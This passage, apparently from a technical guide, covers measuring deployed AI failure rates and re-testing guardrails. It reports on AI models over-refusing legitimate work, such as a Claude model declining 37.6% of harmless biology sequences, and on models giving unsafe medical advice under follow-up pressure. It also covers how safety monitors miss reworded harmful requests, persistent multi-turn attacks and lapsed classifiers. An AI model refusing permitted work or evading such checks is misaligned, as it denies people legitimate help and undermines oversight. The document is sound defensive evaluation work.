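The last explanation would mean the rise was partly an artefact of who leaves feedback. An operator that measures its failure rate on rated conversations has the same problem. It would do better to store a small random sample of each month's traffic, or at least the grader's labels for that sample, so that it can make a fair comparison a year later.

User ratings are also a poor way to detect this kind of failure. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and so did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval fell well below average only when users had acted on advice and regretted it. If the highly rated conversations become more common, average satisfaction could rise along with the failure rate.

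### How the mix has changed

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) provides the best evidence on ChatGPT's mix of uses, having used models to classify a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations. The share of consumer messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Total traffic grew from 451 million to 2.6 billion messages a day over the same period, so non-work messages increased eightfold and work messages a little more than threefold.

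Most of this change came from existing users who started to use ChatGPT differently, rather than from new users. An operator that looks only at who is signing up would miss most of such a shift.

Claude.ai has moved in the same direction. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Coding has been moving from the chat service to products that developers build on Anthropic's programming interface (API). Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks grew by 14% in the API and shrank by 18% in Claude.ai. The mix of uses can therefore move in opposite directions in two products that run on the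 same models, so an operator needs separate weights for each.

The mix of uses also changes with the day of the week and the time of year. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up about 35% of chats on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more about medical problems and emotional support. A difference in failure rate between a Sunday and the following Monday would therefore mostly reflect the change in use. Just before the American filing deadline in April, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The December sample in *Who's in Charge?* covers a whole week, so it includes both weekdays and a weekend, but the week before Christmas may not be typical for conversations about relationships.

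### New languages and younger users

According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly write in a language other than English. Relative growth since July 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have gained the most relative to their starting share. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion users and that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in nearly every country.

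These statistics leave out anyone who gives an age under 18, so they cannot show how many children use the service. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested how well models answer children's questions. They wrote 500 questions that a child of 7 to 11 might ask, on subjects from bullying to sexual content. They put these to 13 models in three ways: with no sign that a child was asking, with hints in the wording, and with a system prompt that gave the age range. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, suitable language and emotional support.

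With no hint that the user was a child, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Hints raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and stating the child's age raised them by 1.67. The grader marked 88% of the answers given without hints as unsuited to a child's level of development and 80% as not protective enough, for instance because they didn't send the child to a trusted adult.

The percentages are high partly because a model that cannot tell it is talking to a child will answer as if to an adult, and many of those answers would be fine for an adult. The grader was also the strictest of the seven the researchers compared. Still, the test shows that the same answer can be acceptable for one user and a failure for another. It also suggests a simple fix for a service that knows its users are children, which is to put their age in the system prompt.

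Arif and colleagues translated the questions without hints into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. Scores in Urdu were significantly lower than in English, Mandarin or Hindi, while scores in Hindi did not differ significantly from those in English. The drop in Urdu was worst for small models such as Llama 3.2 3B, and several stronger models did as well in Urdu as in English or better. If an operator switches to a smaller model to save money, its failure rate might therefore rise sharply among Urdu speakers even though its English test results stay the same.

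### Longer conversations

Many safety tests consist of a single question and answer, but people in a chat ask follow-up questions. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, used 500 invented medical conversations to measure how much difference this makes. In each, the user describes a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks for medication advice. The user then sends two follow-up messages that seek the same advice in another way, for example by asking what doctors usually prescribe. All eight models received the same user messages, and GPT-4o graded the replies. On a sample of 400 conversations, its labels matched those of two physicians 94% of the time.

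Across the models, 26.4% of first replies gave unsafe guidance, compared with 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. Among conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. Grok 4.3 had the lowest share, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 96.2%.

The average failure rate per reply is 47.5%, but 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. If the three replies in a conversation had failed independently, the formula from the previous section would give 87%. The actual figure is lower because failures cluster in the same conversations. An operator therefore cannot calculate its failure rate per conversation from its rate per reply alone, and has to measure the conversation rate separately.

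These rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, because every user in the test had already stated a dangerous plan. The models also ran without a system prompt and, where possible, without extended reasoning. The later messages differed from the first in wording as well as position, so the test measures the effect of follow-up questions but gives little evidence about the effect of conversation length. The failure rate fell from the second reply to the third, which is another reason to doubt that failures simply accumulate as a conversation gets longer.

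Other experiments also find that single-question tests overstate reliability. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) presented the possible answers to medical test questions over several turns instead of all at once. Across 17 models, this reduced accuracy, and the ability to decline to answer when every suggestion was wrong, by an average of up to 30%. In real traffic, Sharma and colleagues found that in most clusters with reality distortion potential, the problem worsened as the conversation went on. Typically the user sought confirmation of a belief, received it, and built on it. Conversations in which users delegated moral judgements or actions were more often stable.

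If an operator's average conversation grows from three turns to ten, it should expect its failure rate per conversation to change. It can also group traffic by conversation length and calculate separate failure rates for short and long conversations.

### Unplanned uses, reliance and attackers

People bring a general-purpose assistant problems that its operator never tested. ChatGPT receives 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including claims, prices and eligibility, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing work tasks. The imaginary shop could face this on a smaller scale if customers started asking whether a kettle with a damaged cord is safe to use. Its refund tests would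 not cover the question, so this group of questions would have a growing weight and an unknown failure rate.

Familiarity also changes how people use a system. In a sample of accounts, OpenAI found that six months after signing up, ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. In the Claude.ai study, distortion potential was more common the more a user seemed to rely on the assistant, and the most dependent users consulted it before almost every action. But the researchers saw each conversation separately and could not follow individuals, so they can't tell whether long use makes people dependent or dependent people use it more.

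A milder form of reliance is checking the model's work less. Anthropic found that people who wrote a blog post in the chat service or in Cowork, its product for office tasks, typically had 13 exchanges with the model. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the typical session that produced a blog post had only one human message. If users stop reviewing intermediate steps, mistakes they would once have corrected will reach the final result. The rate of failed outcomes can then rise even if the model makes no more mistakes.

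Attackers look for the requests most likely to fail. A larger system is probably a more attractive target, since it holds more data and a working trick can be reused more widely. Even a tiny share of traffic would matter. If attackers sent 0.01% of requests and succeeded with 20% of them, they would cause 2 failures per 100,000 requests. If their share rose to 0.1%, they would cause 20. For comparison, Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 assisted with violent wrongdoing in about 16 of every 100,000 replies in ChatGPT.

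Attackers can also keep trying. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed simulated users who pursued a harmful aim over as many as 101 turns, and found that a high rate of safe answers early in a conversation did not guarantee a high rate later. As in the medical test, the design does not separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of persistence. The 8% and 0.076% figures from Claude.ai exclude such attacks because the screening step removed users with malicious intent.

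### When growth lowers the rate

New users can also bring easier tasks. Early adopters of Claude tended to use it for demanding technical tasks, while the tasks most typical of newer users include writing haikus, checking sports scores and planning food for a party. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the schooling needed to write the average prompt on Claude.ai fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the time a person would need to do the task alone fell by about two minutes. Anthropic attributes much of this to a wider range of users and to coding moving away from Claude.ai. If Claude fails less often on simple factual questions than on programming tasks, this change lowers its overall failure rate.

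Chatterji and colleagues found similar evidence in ChatGPT use. Requests for information or advice were growing faster than requests to produce something, and the answers to them scored higher on both user ratings and an automated measure of satisfaction. Satisfaction is only a rough guide, though, because Claude's users also gave good ratings to conversations with distortion potential.

Inexperience, however, is associated with a higher failure rate. People who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. Comparing people on the same narrow tasks reduced the gap to about 3 points, and adding controls for model, country and type of use brought it to about 4. Experienced users may have learned to write better prompts, but people who got poor results may also have left before reaching six months. Either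 way, a sudden influx of new users could bring easier tasks and a lower success rate on each task.

The failure rate can fall while the number of failures rises. Suppose that on a normal day the shop's assistant handles 5,000 refund requests, of which 3% fail, and 5,000 questions about deliveries, of which 0.2% fail. That makes 160 failures, or 1.6%. In December it handles 8,000 refund requests and 32,000 delivery questions a day, and each type fails at the same rate as before. The overall rate falls to 0.76%, but there are now 304 failures a day, 240 of them in refund requests.

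Whether the failure rate rises or falls also depends on which failure the operator counts. If a larger share of conversations is personal, there will probably be fewer coding errors per thousand requests and more bad advice about relationships. A single rate combining the two could stay flat while both changed.

### How much rates vary while one model is in service

Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. They calculated weekly rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools, and expressed each change as the ratio of the higher rate to the lower. The finding holds for the median kind of misbehaviour, but above the 75th percentile the larger changes tended to come with a new model.

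The researchers warn that system-prompt updates and other adjustments during each deployment confound the comparison. Chance probably contributes too. The GPT-5.2 sample has about 200,000 conversations from just over seven weeks, or about 27,000 a week. Unsafe answers about self-harm occurred in 5 of every 100,000 replies. A failure that rare would appear only once or twice in a weekly sample, and its measured rate could easily double from one week to the next.

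Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of traffic. They had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in conversations from two periods: December 2025 and January 2026, when GPT-5.2 was in service, and March 2026, when GPT-5.4 was. The model and the test environment were the same, so any difference had to come from the conversations or from chance. The rate of the most affected kind of misbehaviour differed by a factor of about 2.5 between the two sets of conversations. Some of that difference may be due to GPT-5.2, because the conversations from the first period included its replies.

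A factor of 2.5 in a few months is large for an operator already close to its limit, but it was smaller than the largest errors caused by differences between the test environment and the live service. Williams and colleagues suggest that forecasts would improve if they used only the most recent conversations, although a short window can miss seasonal uses such as tax questions.

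## Re-testing guardrails after launch

Changes in traffic affect guardrails as well as the model. An operator sets a classifier's threshold using the requests available at launch, and that threshold may sort next year's requests much less accurately. A guardrail can also stop running without anyone noticing.

### Five kinds of guardrail, two kinds of error

Any guardrail can let a bad case through (a miss) or block a good one (a false alarm). In the imaginary shop, the errors might look like this:

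| Guardrail | How it works | A miss | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The developer trains the model to decline certain requests | The assistant gives unsafe advice about a damaged cord | It refuses to explain how to descale a kettle |
| Input or output classifier | A separate model scores the message or the reply | A reply containing another customer's address gets through | An angry but legitimate complaint gets blocked |
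| Fixed rule | Ordinary code looks for a pattern or label | The code overlooks a foreign phone number | It masks an order number that resembles a card number |
| Tool permission | Software refuses or holds an action | A wrong $40 refund falls below the $50 approval limit | A correct $60 refund waits for approval |
| Hand-over to a person | The system passes the case to staff | A hurried employee approves a false claim | A simple question sits in a queue |

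Trained refusals and classifiers depend on how a model interprets the text, so unfamiliar wording can change the result. Fixed rules and permissions are more predictable but cover only the cases somebody foresaw.

Written instructions are easy to mistake for permission limits. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in the instruction files that developers write for Claude Code and found that only 4.4% had a matching built-in control. Unless the developer adds another control, the rest work only as long as the model follows them.

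Operators often combine several kinds of guardrail. To protect its models against the most dangerous misuse, Anthropic runs classifiers that block replies in real time and more powerful ones that later search for attempts to get around the safeguards. It also exempts some users from the blocking, so any test of these guardrails has to cover the list of exemptions too.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

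Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests that the guardrail blocks (its detection rate), and *f* the share of good requests that it blocks (its false-alarm rate). The share of blocks that are correct is

*dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

The table applies this to one million requests, with a false-alarm rate of 1% throughout.

| Harmful requests | Detection rate | Harmful requests missed | Good requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
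|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 200 | 9,990 | 7.4% |

In the first row, the guardrail correctly classifies 99% of harmful requests and 99% of good ones, yet about 99% of its blocks are mistakes because good requests outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct blocks to 9%.

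In the second row, ten times as many harmful requests arrive, and misses also grow tenfold. In the third, new kinds of input have cut the detection rate to 80%, and the guardrail misses 200 harmful requests. The total number of blocks falls only slightly, from 10,980 in the first row to 10,790 in the third. An operator that watched only this total would probably take the drop for ordinary variation.

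Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, calls this kind of failure silent because a classifier produces no error message when it becomes less accurate. The operator finds out only when somebody labels its decisions, which may take days or weeks.

### Guardrail models on unfamiliar data

Recent studies have found larger falls than one from 99% to 80%. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guard models (classifiers built from language models) on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from published collections and 33.8% on 145 newly written ones.

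Young suspects that the public prompts were in the guard models' training data. The new prompts were also subtler, so the 57-point gap reflects their difficulty as well as their unfamiliarity. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had a gap of only 6.5 points, but it sometimes produced harmful content instead of a classification.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) separates the two effects better. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets with 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts. The main classifier had an AUC of 0.996 when tested in the usual way, on unseen prompts from the same datasets. AUC is the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on that dataset. Across four models, the usual test overstated the AUC by 8.0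 to 16.5 points.

One likely reason is that many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could score well by recognising a dataset's formatting. Another classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Reweighting the data and other standard remedies did not close the gap.

Guardrails can miss more harmful requests when the wording changes, even if the topic stays the same. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, and human annotators checked that the intent had not changed. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the most explicit versions and 340 of the least explicit ones. Four guard models, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, also caught fewer of the less explicit versions. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the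 most explicit versions but only 15% of the least explicit ones. Of the 340 least explicit versions that Gemma answered, the guards caught between 4% and 55%.

**Other languages.** The guard models PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard cover 17 and 119 languages respectively, according to their developers. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the training data for such models rely heavily on machine translation from English, and independent tests have been less encouraging. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, one model scored 98.6 out of 100 in English, but high English scores did not carry over to languages with little training data.

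Training a guard model on the languages it will check helps. *IndicGuard* (2026) presents a guard model for English and ten Indian languages, with an average gap between them of only about 0.01 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested the trained refusals of 61 model configurations in ten languages and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little available training data, so an operator has to test every language it serves, including English.

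**Long conversations.** Results depend heavily on the guard. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a small version of Llama Guard 3 had an AUC close to 1 on synthetic conversations but only 0.695 on conversations written by people, while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997. The input may also exceed a guard's limit. In *AgentDoG* (2026), complete records of agents' work overflowed the 8,192-token limit of Google's ShieldGemma, so the researchers had to give the model one turn at a time.

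**Tool use.** Guards designed for chat do worst on records of agents using tools. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic records of this kind, averaging nine turns, of which 497 are unsafe by design. Qwen3Guard detected 0.4% of the unsafe records, Llama Guard 3 detected 3.8%, and Llama Guard 4 detected 30.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with a suitable prompt, detected 87.1%, but its precision was 68.5%, and it also flagged about 40% of the safe records. Unsafe actions are far rarer in live traffic, so almost all the alarms from a guard with that false-alarm rate would be false.

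Specialised training can also improve guardrails. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to check each tool action before the agent carries it out. On two test environments, the guard cut successful attacks by 77.3% on average, while the agents' score for useful work fell by 2.8 points.

### Blocking good requests

Researchers usually measure over-blocking with harmless prompts that look suspicious, such as those in the common test sets XSTest and OR-Bench. Results on these sets are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. *PGuard* (2026) presents a family of guard models that wrongly blocked between 6% and 15% of the prompts in these two sets, compared with 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries from real traffic. Even a 3.7% rate would mean about 37,000 wrongly blocked queries per million harmless text queries. On harmless queries that included images, the rate was at most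 0.6%, so an overall average could hide the higher rate for text.

Trained refusals vary even more. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 37.6% of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 with none. A laboratory that switched from Opus to Sonnet would have far more of its legitimate work blocked, even if it left its own guardrails unchanged.

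The two errors usually trade off. In Young's tests, the Llama Guard models passed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but detected only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. Fixing one error can also bring back the other. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on requests at all levels of explicitness, which raised its detection rate from 24% to 89% on the requests that Gemma answered. But adding harmless prompts from an over-blocking benchmark, an obvious way to reduce false alarms, eliminated the gains on other test sets. Operators should therefore measure both errors again after every adjustment.

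### Why a second layer helps less than expected

Suppose two guardrails each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1%. But the same requests tend to be hard for both. For two layers that check the same inputs, with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share that gets past both:

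*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' misses. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, ten get past both layers if *ρ* is 0, and 55 do if *ρ* is 0.5. If *ρ* is 1, all 100 requests that the first layer misses also get past the second, so the second layer adds nothing.

Karne found that 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. Adding a monitor adds false alarms, so a fair comparison keeps the total false-alarm rate constant. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best single monitor let through 153 of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were blunt but answered when they were less explicit. All seven monitors together, adjusted to the same total rate, let through 184.

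False alarms add up because any layer can block a request. Seven independent layers that each wrongly block 1% of good requests would together block 6.8%. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, estimates a rate of 7.8% for its seven layers and calls that unacceptable for a public service. It proposes letting a weak warning from one layer raise a risk score instead of causing a refusal, and projects that this would bring the rate below 3%. Both of its rates come from modelling, not measurement.

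Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a seven-layer guardrail system. From the layers' separate results, they predicted that it would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. One possible reason is that some layers alter the prompt before the next layer receives it. Most operators will never run such aggressive guardrails, but the result is a good reason to test the assembled system as well as its parts.

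### A re-testing routine

No study establishes how often an operator should re-test, and Rao and colleagues list the best schedule as an open question. A sensible minimum is to test at regular intervals and whenever the operator changes the model, the system prompt or a tool, or starts serving users in a new language. The routine below has five parts because each can find problems that the others miss.

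The first part is a fixed set of harmful and harmless examples, which lets the operator compare results across dates and versions. The operator should keep it private, since vendors may train on public prompts. With 500 harmful examples, the operator can measure an 80% detection rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, which is enough to notice a fall from 99% to 80%. Measuring false alarms takes more examples because they are rarer. The 10,000 harmless prompts that Karne used to set thresholds are enough to measure a 1% rate to within about 0.2 points.

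A fixed test set becomes outdated as traffic changes, so the operator also needs a fresh set of recent requests, with extra examples of new languages, long conversations and new tools. People label these requests without seeing the guardrail's decision. It is better to test the guardrail on requests newer than those used to tune it, for example by tuning on requests up to May and testing on June's. Once the team has used June's requests for tuning, it needs a newer set for the next test. Holding out a random part of the tuning data is not enough, as classifiers in Fomin's study still scored 0.997 on official test sets from the same sources as their training data.

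The third part is human review of both blocked and passed requests. Blocked requests are either correct blocks or false alarms, so reviewers can find misses only among the passed requests. In the third row of the table above, the 989,210 passed requests include 200 misses.

Finding the guardrail's misses by random sampling is slow, because a sample of 1,000 passed requests would have only an 18% chance of containing even one. The operator can speed this up with a second, more sensitive classifier. If it picked out 5,000 of the passed requests and these included 100 of the misses, reviewers who read 500 of the 5,000 would find about ten. But the second classifier may overlook the same kinds of requests as the first, so reviewers should also read some passed requests chosen at random.

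Checking blocked requests takes less reading than checking allowed ones. A random sample of 300 would show the share of correct blocks to within about 3 percentage points, and which topics and languages are most affected by false alarms. The operator can correct the measured rates for reviewers' mistakes. Whoever is responsible for the risk should decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

The log should show which layer refused each request, because an operator that counts only total refusals could miss a guardrail that blocks nothing. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted a guard's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. When the guard received the same input as it would in a live system, it produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. In a test that used a plainer version of the input, which no live guard would receive, its share was 99%. When the requests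 came through a channel that the guard could not read, its share was zero, although the model still refused many of them.

Fourth, the operator should schedule red-teaming of the guardrails and vary the methods from one round to the next. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, a guard classifier cut the success rate of one type of attack from 74% to 3%, but another type that took a thirtieth of the effort still succeeded 19% of the time. The model it protected was old and had weak safety training, so these rates don't apply to current systems, but they do show that a good result against one method doesn't mean a guardrail will hold up against others.

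### Checking that each guardrail is still running

The last part of the routine is the simplest, but well-resourced companies have failed at it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed that August. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so reviewers received no record of flagged traffic.

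Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still concluded that other such gaps were now more likely to exist.

Fixed rules can stop working too. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* that in January 2026 Microsoft identified a bug that let its assistant summarise emails labelled confidential, even where customers had active policies against this.

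A guardrail can also run but fail to return a usable result. Some operators use reasoning models as classifiers, and these models produce hidden reasoning before they answer. Leong found that with a limit of 16 tokens, three of these models, including OpenAI's o3, returned no valid score for any of 100 requests. The surrounding software may then replace the empty reply with a default score, which can look like a normal result. Operators should count empty or unreadable replies as guardrail failures and send those requests to a backup check.

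To catch such faults, the shop could send a harmless test message through each route into the system every hour. Every classifier should block this message, and the shop could confirm that both the block and the log entry appear. It could test permissions the same way, by requesting a refund above the limit on a dummy account. Counting blocks for each route also helps, because the total can look normal when one small route has none. If the shop starts to accept photos of broken kettles, it adds a new route that a text classifier does not cover.

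### Whether better models make guardrails unnecessary

One case for dropping a separate guardrail is that newer models may refuse harmful requests more reliably, while the guardrail costs money and blocks some good requests. Karne's results partly support this. Every monitor was better at catching requests the model would have refused anyway than requests it would have answered, and blocking a request the model would have refused prevents no harm. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the model's own training may still keep a system safe when its guard contributes nothing.

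The relevant measure of a guardrail is how many harmful answers it prevents that the model would otherwise have given. An operator can estimate this offline by replaying requests without the guardrail and grading the replies. Suppose a classifier blocks 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, along with 9,990 good ones, but the model alone would have refused 960 of those 990. The classifier then prevents only 30 harmful answers. Blocking that many good requests would not be justified if the 30 answers were merely rude, but it might be if they were instructions that could kill many people.

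This argument can justify removing a particular classifier, but it doesn't extend to every guardrail. Even a highly capable model may refund a customer twice if the order database is out of date. A permission limit caps the loss from such a mistake without relying on the model's judgement. An operator can also tighten a classifier without retraining the model, and operators that rent their model usually have no other way to change how requests are classified. Trained refusals change whenever the operator switches models, as the differences between the three Claude models show.

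The developers of the strongest models still use separate guardrails. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company's generally released models ship with classifiers, and that it has asked outside organisations testing unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards to commit to extra precautions. This is evidence of what Anthropic believes, not of how much harm the classifiers prevent. A replay test on the operator's own traffic would be better evidence if it included the unfamiliar requests on which the model and the guardrail are most likely to fail together.

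## Estimating the failure rate on live traffic

The most direct way to learn how often a system fails is to grade a sample of its real conversations. The operator writes criteria for the failure, draws a random sample, removes personal data and grades the sample. The operator then compares the grader's judgements with people's, corrects for the grader's errors and reports the result with an uncertainty interval. When failures are rare, a small mistake at any of these steps can cause an error in the estimate larger than the failure rate.

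### From written criteria to a graded sample

Suppose the shop wants to know how often its assistant wrongly refuses a refund. Two reviewers need to apply "wrongly" in the same way. The criteria might count a refusal as wrong if the policy in force that day entitled the customer to a refund and the assistant neither granted it nor passed the case to staff. The grader also needs an option for conversations in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model told to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however small.

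The operator also has to choose whether to measure failures per message, per conversation or per user, because these rates can differ widely. Suppose a grader checks every message and wrongly flags one in 100,000. A user who sends 50 messages a week has about a one in 2,000 chance of a wrong flag each week, which may well exceed the true weekly rate of serious failures per user.

User complaints can't replace a random sample, in which every conversation has an equal, or at least known, chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. They found only a weak correlation between that share and confirmed user reports. Although Pinterest's rule-breaking content comes from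 users rather than a language model, the measurement problem is much the same.

Before anyone grades the sample, software should replace names, addresses and account numbers with consistent labels, such as "address of customer B". Deleting them can hide a failure. If the assistant gave a customer somebody else's address, a reviewer who sees a blank cannot tell whose it was. A model then usually grades the whole sample, and people grade part of it without seeing the model's grades.

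### How large a random sample has to be

With a perfect grader, the 95% interval around a measured rate *p* extends about 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) to either side. To get within a fraction *d* of the true rate, set this equal to *dp* and solve for *n*:

*n* = 1.96²(1 − *p*) / (*d*²*p*)

For a failure rate of one in 10,000 and a margin of 20%, this gives 3.84 × 0.9999 / (0.04 × 0.0001), or about 960,000 conversations, which would contain about 96 failures. The operator needs roughly that many failures at any low rate, so a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 96,000 conversations and a rate of one in 100 takes about 9,500.

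Grading the largest of these samples would take one person 16,000 hours at one minute per conversation. A shop with 1,000 conversations a day would need more than two and a half years to collect it.

An operator can settle for less precision. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) suggests about a million samples for an event with a probability of one in 100,000, which would produce about ten cases. Ten observed failures are consistent with an expected number from about 5 to 18. That is enough to tell roughly how common the failure is, but not whether an update has halved the failure rate.

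### How accurate model graders are

A grader's accuracy, like a guardrail's, has two parts. Sensitivity is its detection rate, and specificity is one minus its false-alarm rate. Both depend heavily on the task. At Pinterest, the model's accuracy on expert-labelled examples was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy, though individual models differed by more than ten percentage points in the share of violations they caught. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged which of two chatbot answers people had preferred and matched the human verdict 68% of the time. Preferences are partly a matter of taste, so a low match rate is weak evidence of how well a model can check a refund against a written policy.

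Graders' errors often lean in one direction. Anthropic found that Claude, when asked about harms, tends to name an issue even if it is minor, so it may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". This is partly because the prompt encourages clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. That helps when searching for problems, but it lowers specificity, so more harmless responses are flagged and the measured failure rate is inflated.

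A grader can also be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to grade two small models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, Gemma appeared 33 points behind. An operator that replaces its model should therefore measure its grader's accuracy again, even if the grader hasn't changed.

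The check also has to use the operator's own traffic. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups write questions for Claude to answer about real conversations. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations that they could read directly. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual.

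### Correcting for the grader's errors

The flagged rate combines the failures that the grader catches with the good conversations that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 90% flags 0.30% of conversations. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the specificity:

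| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.22% |
| 99.8% | 0.11% |
| 99.7% | 0 |
| 99.6% | −0.11% |

At a specificity of 99.7%, the grader would flag 0.30% of conversations even if the system never failed. A failure rate can't be negative, so a negative estimate means that chance has distorted one of the inputs or that the specificity was measured incorrectly. Sensitivity affects the estimate much less here. With specificity at 99.8%, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 0.11% to 0.13%.

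An honest interval has to include the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate *r*, before small-sample adjustments, as

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *r*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *f* is the flagged rate among *n* conversations, *c* is the specificity measured on *m*₀ good conversations, and *s* is the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ failures. Suppose the model grades 100,000 conversations, and people have labelled 10,000 good ones and 100 failures to measure its accuracy. The estimate of 0.11% then has a 95% interval from about 0.01% to 0.22%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 87% of the variance, so grading more conversations with the model would hardly narrow the interval.

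At a failure rate of 0.11%, people would have to read about 90,000 random conversations to find 100 failures. Operators can instead collect failures from complaints and red-teaming, but these may be more obvious than the average failure, so testing the grader on them may overestimate its sensitivity.

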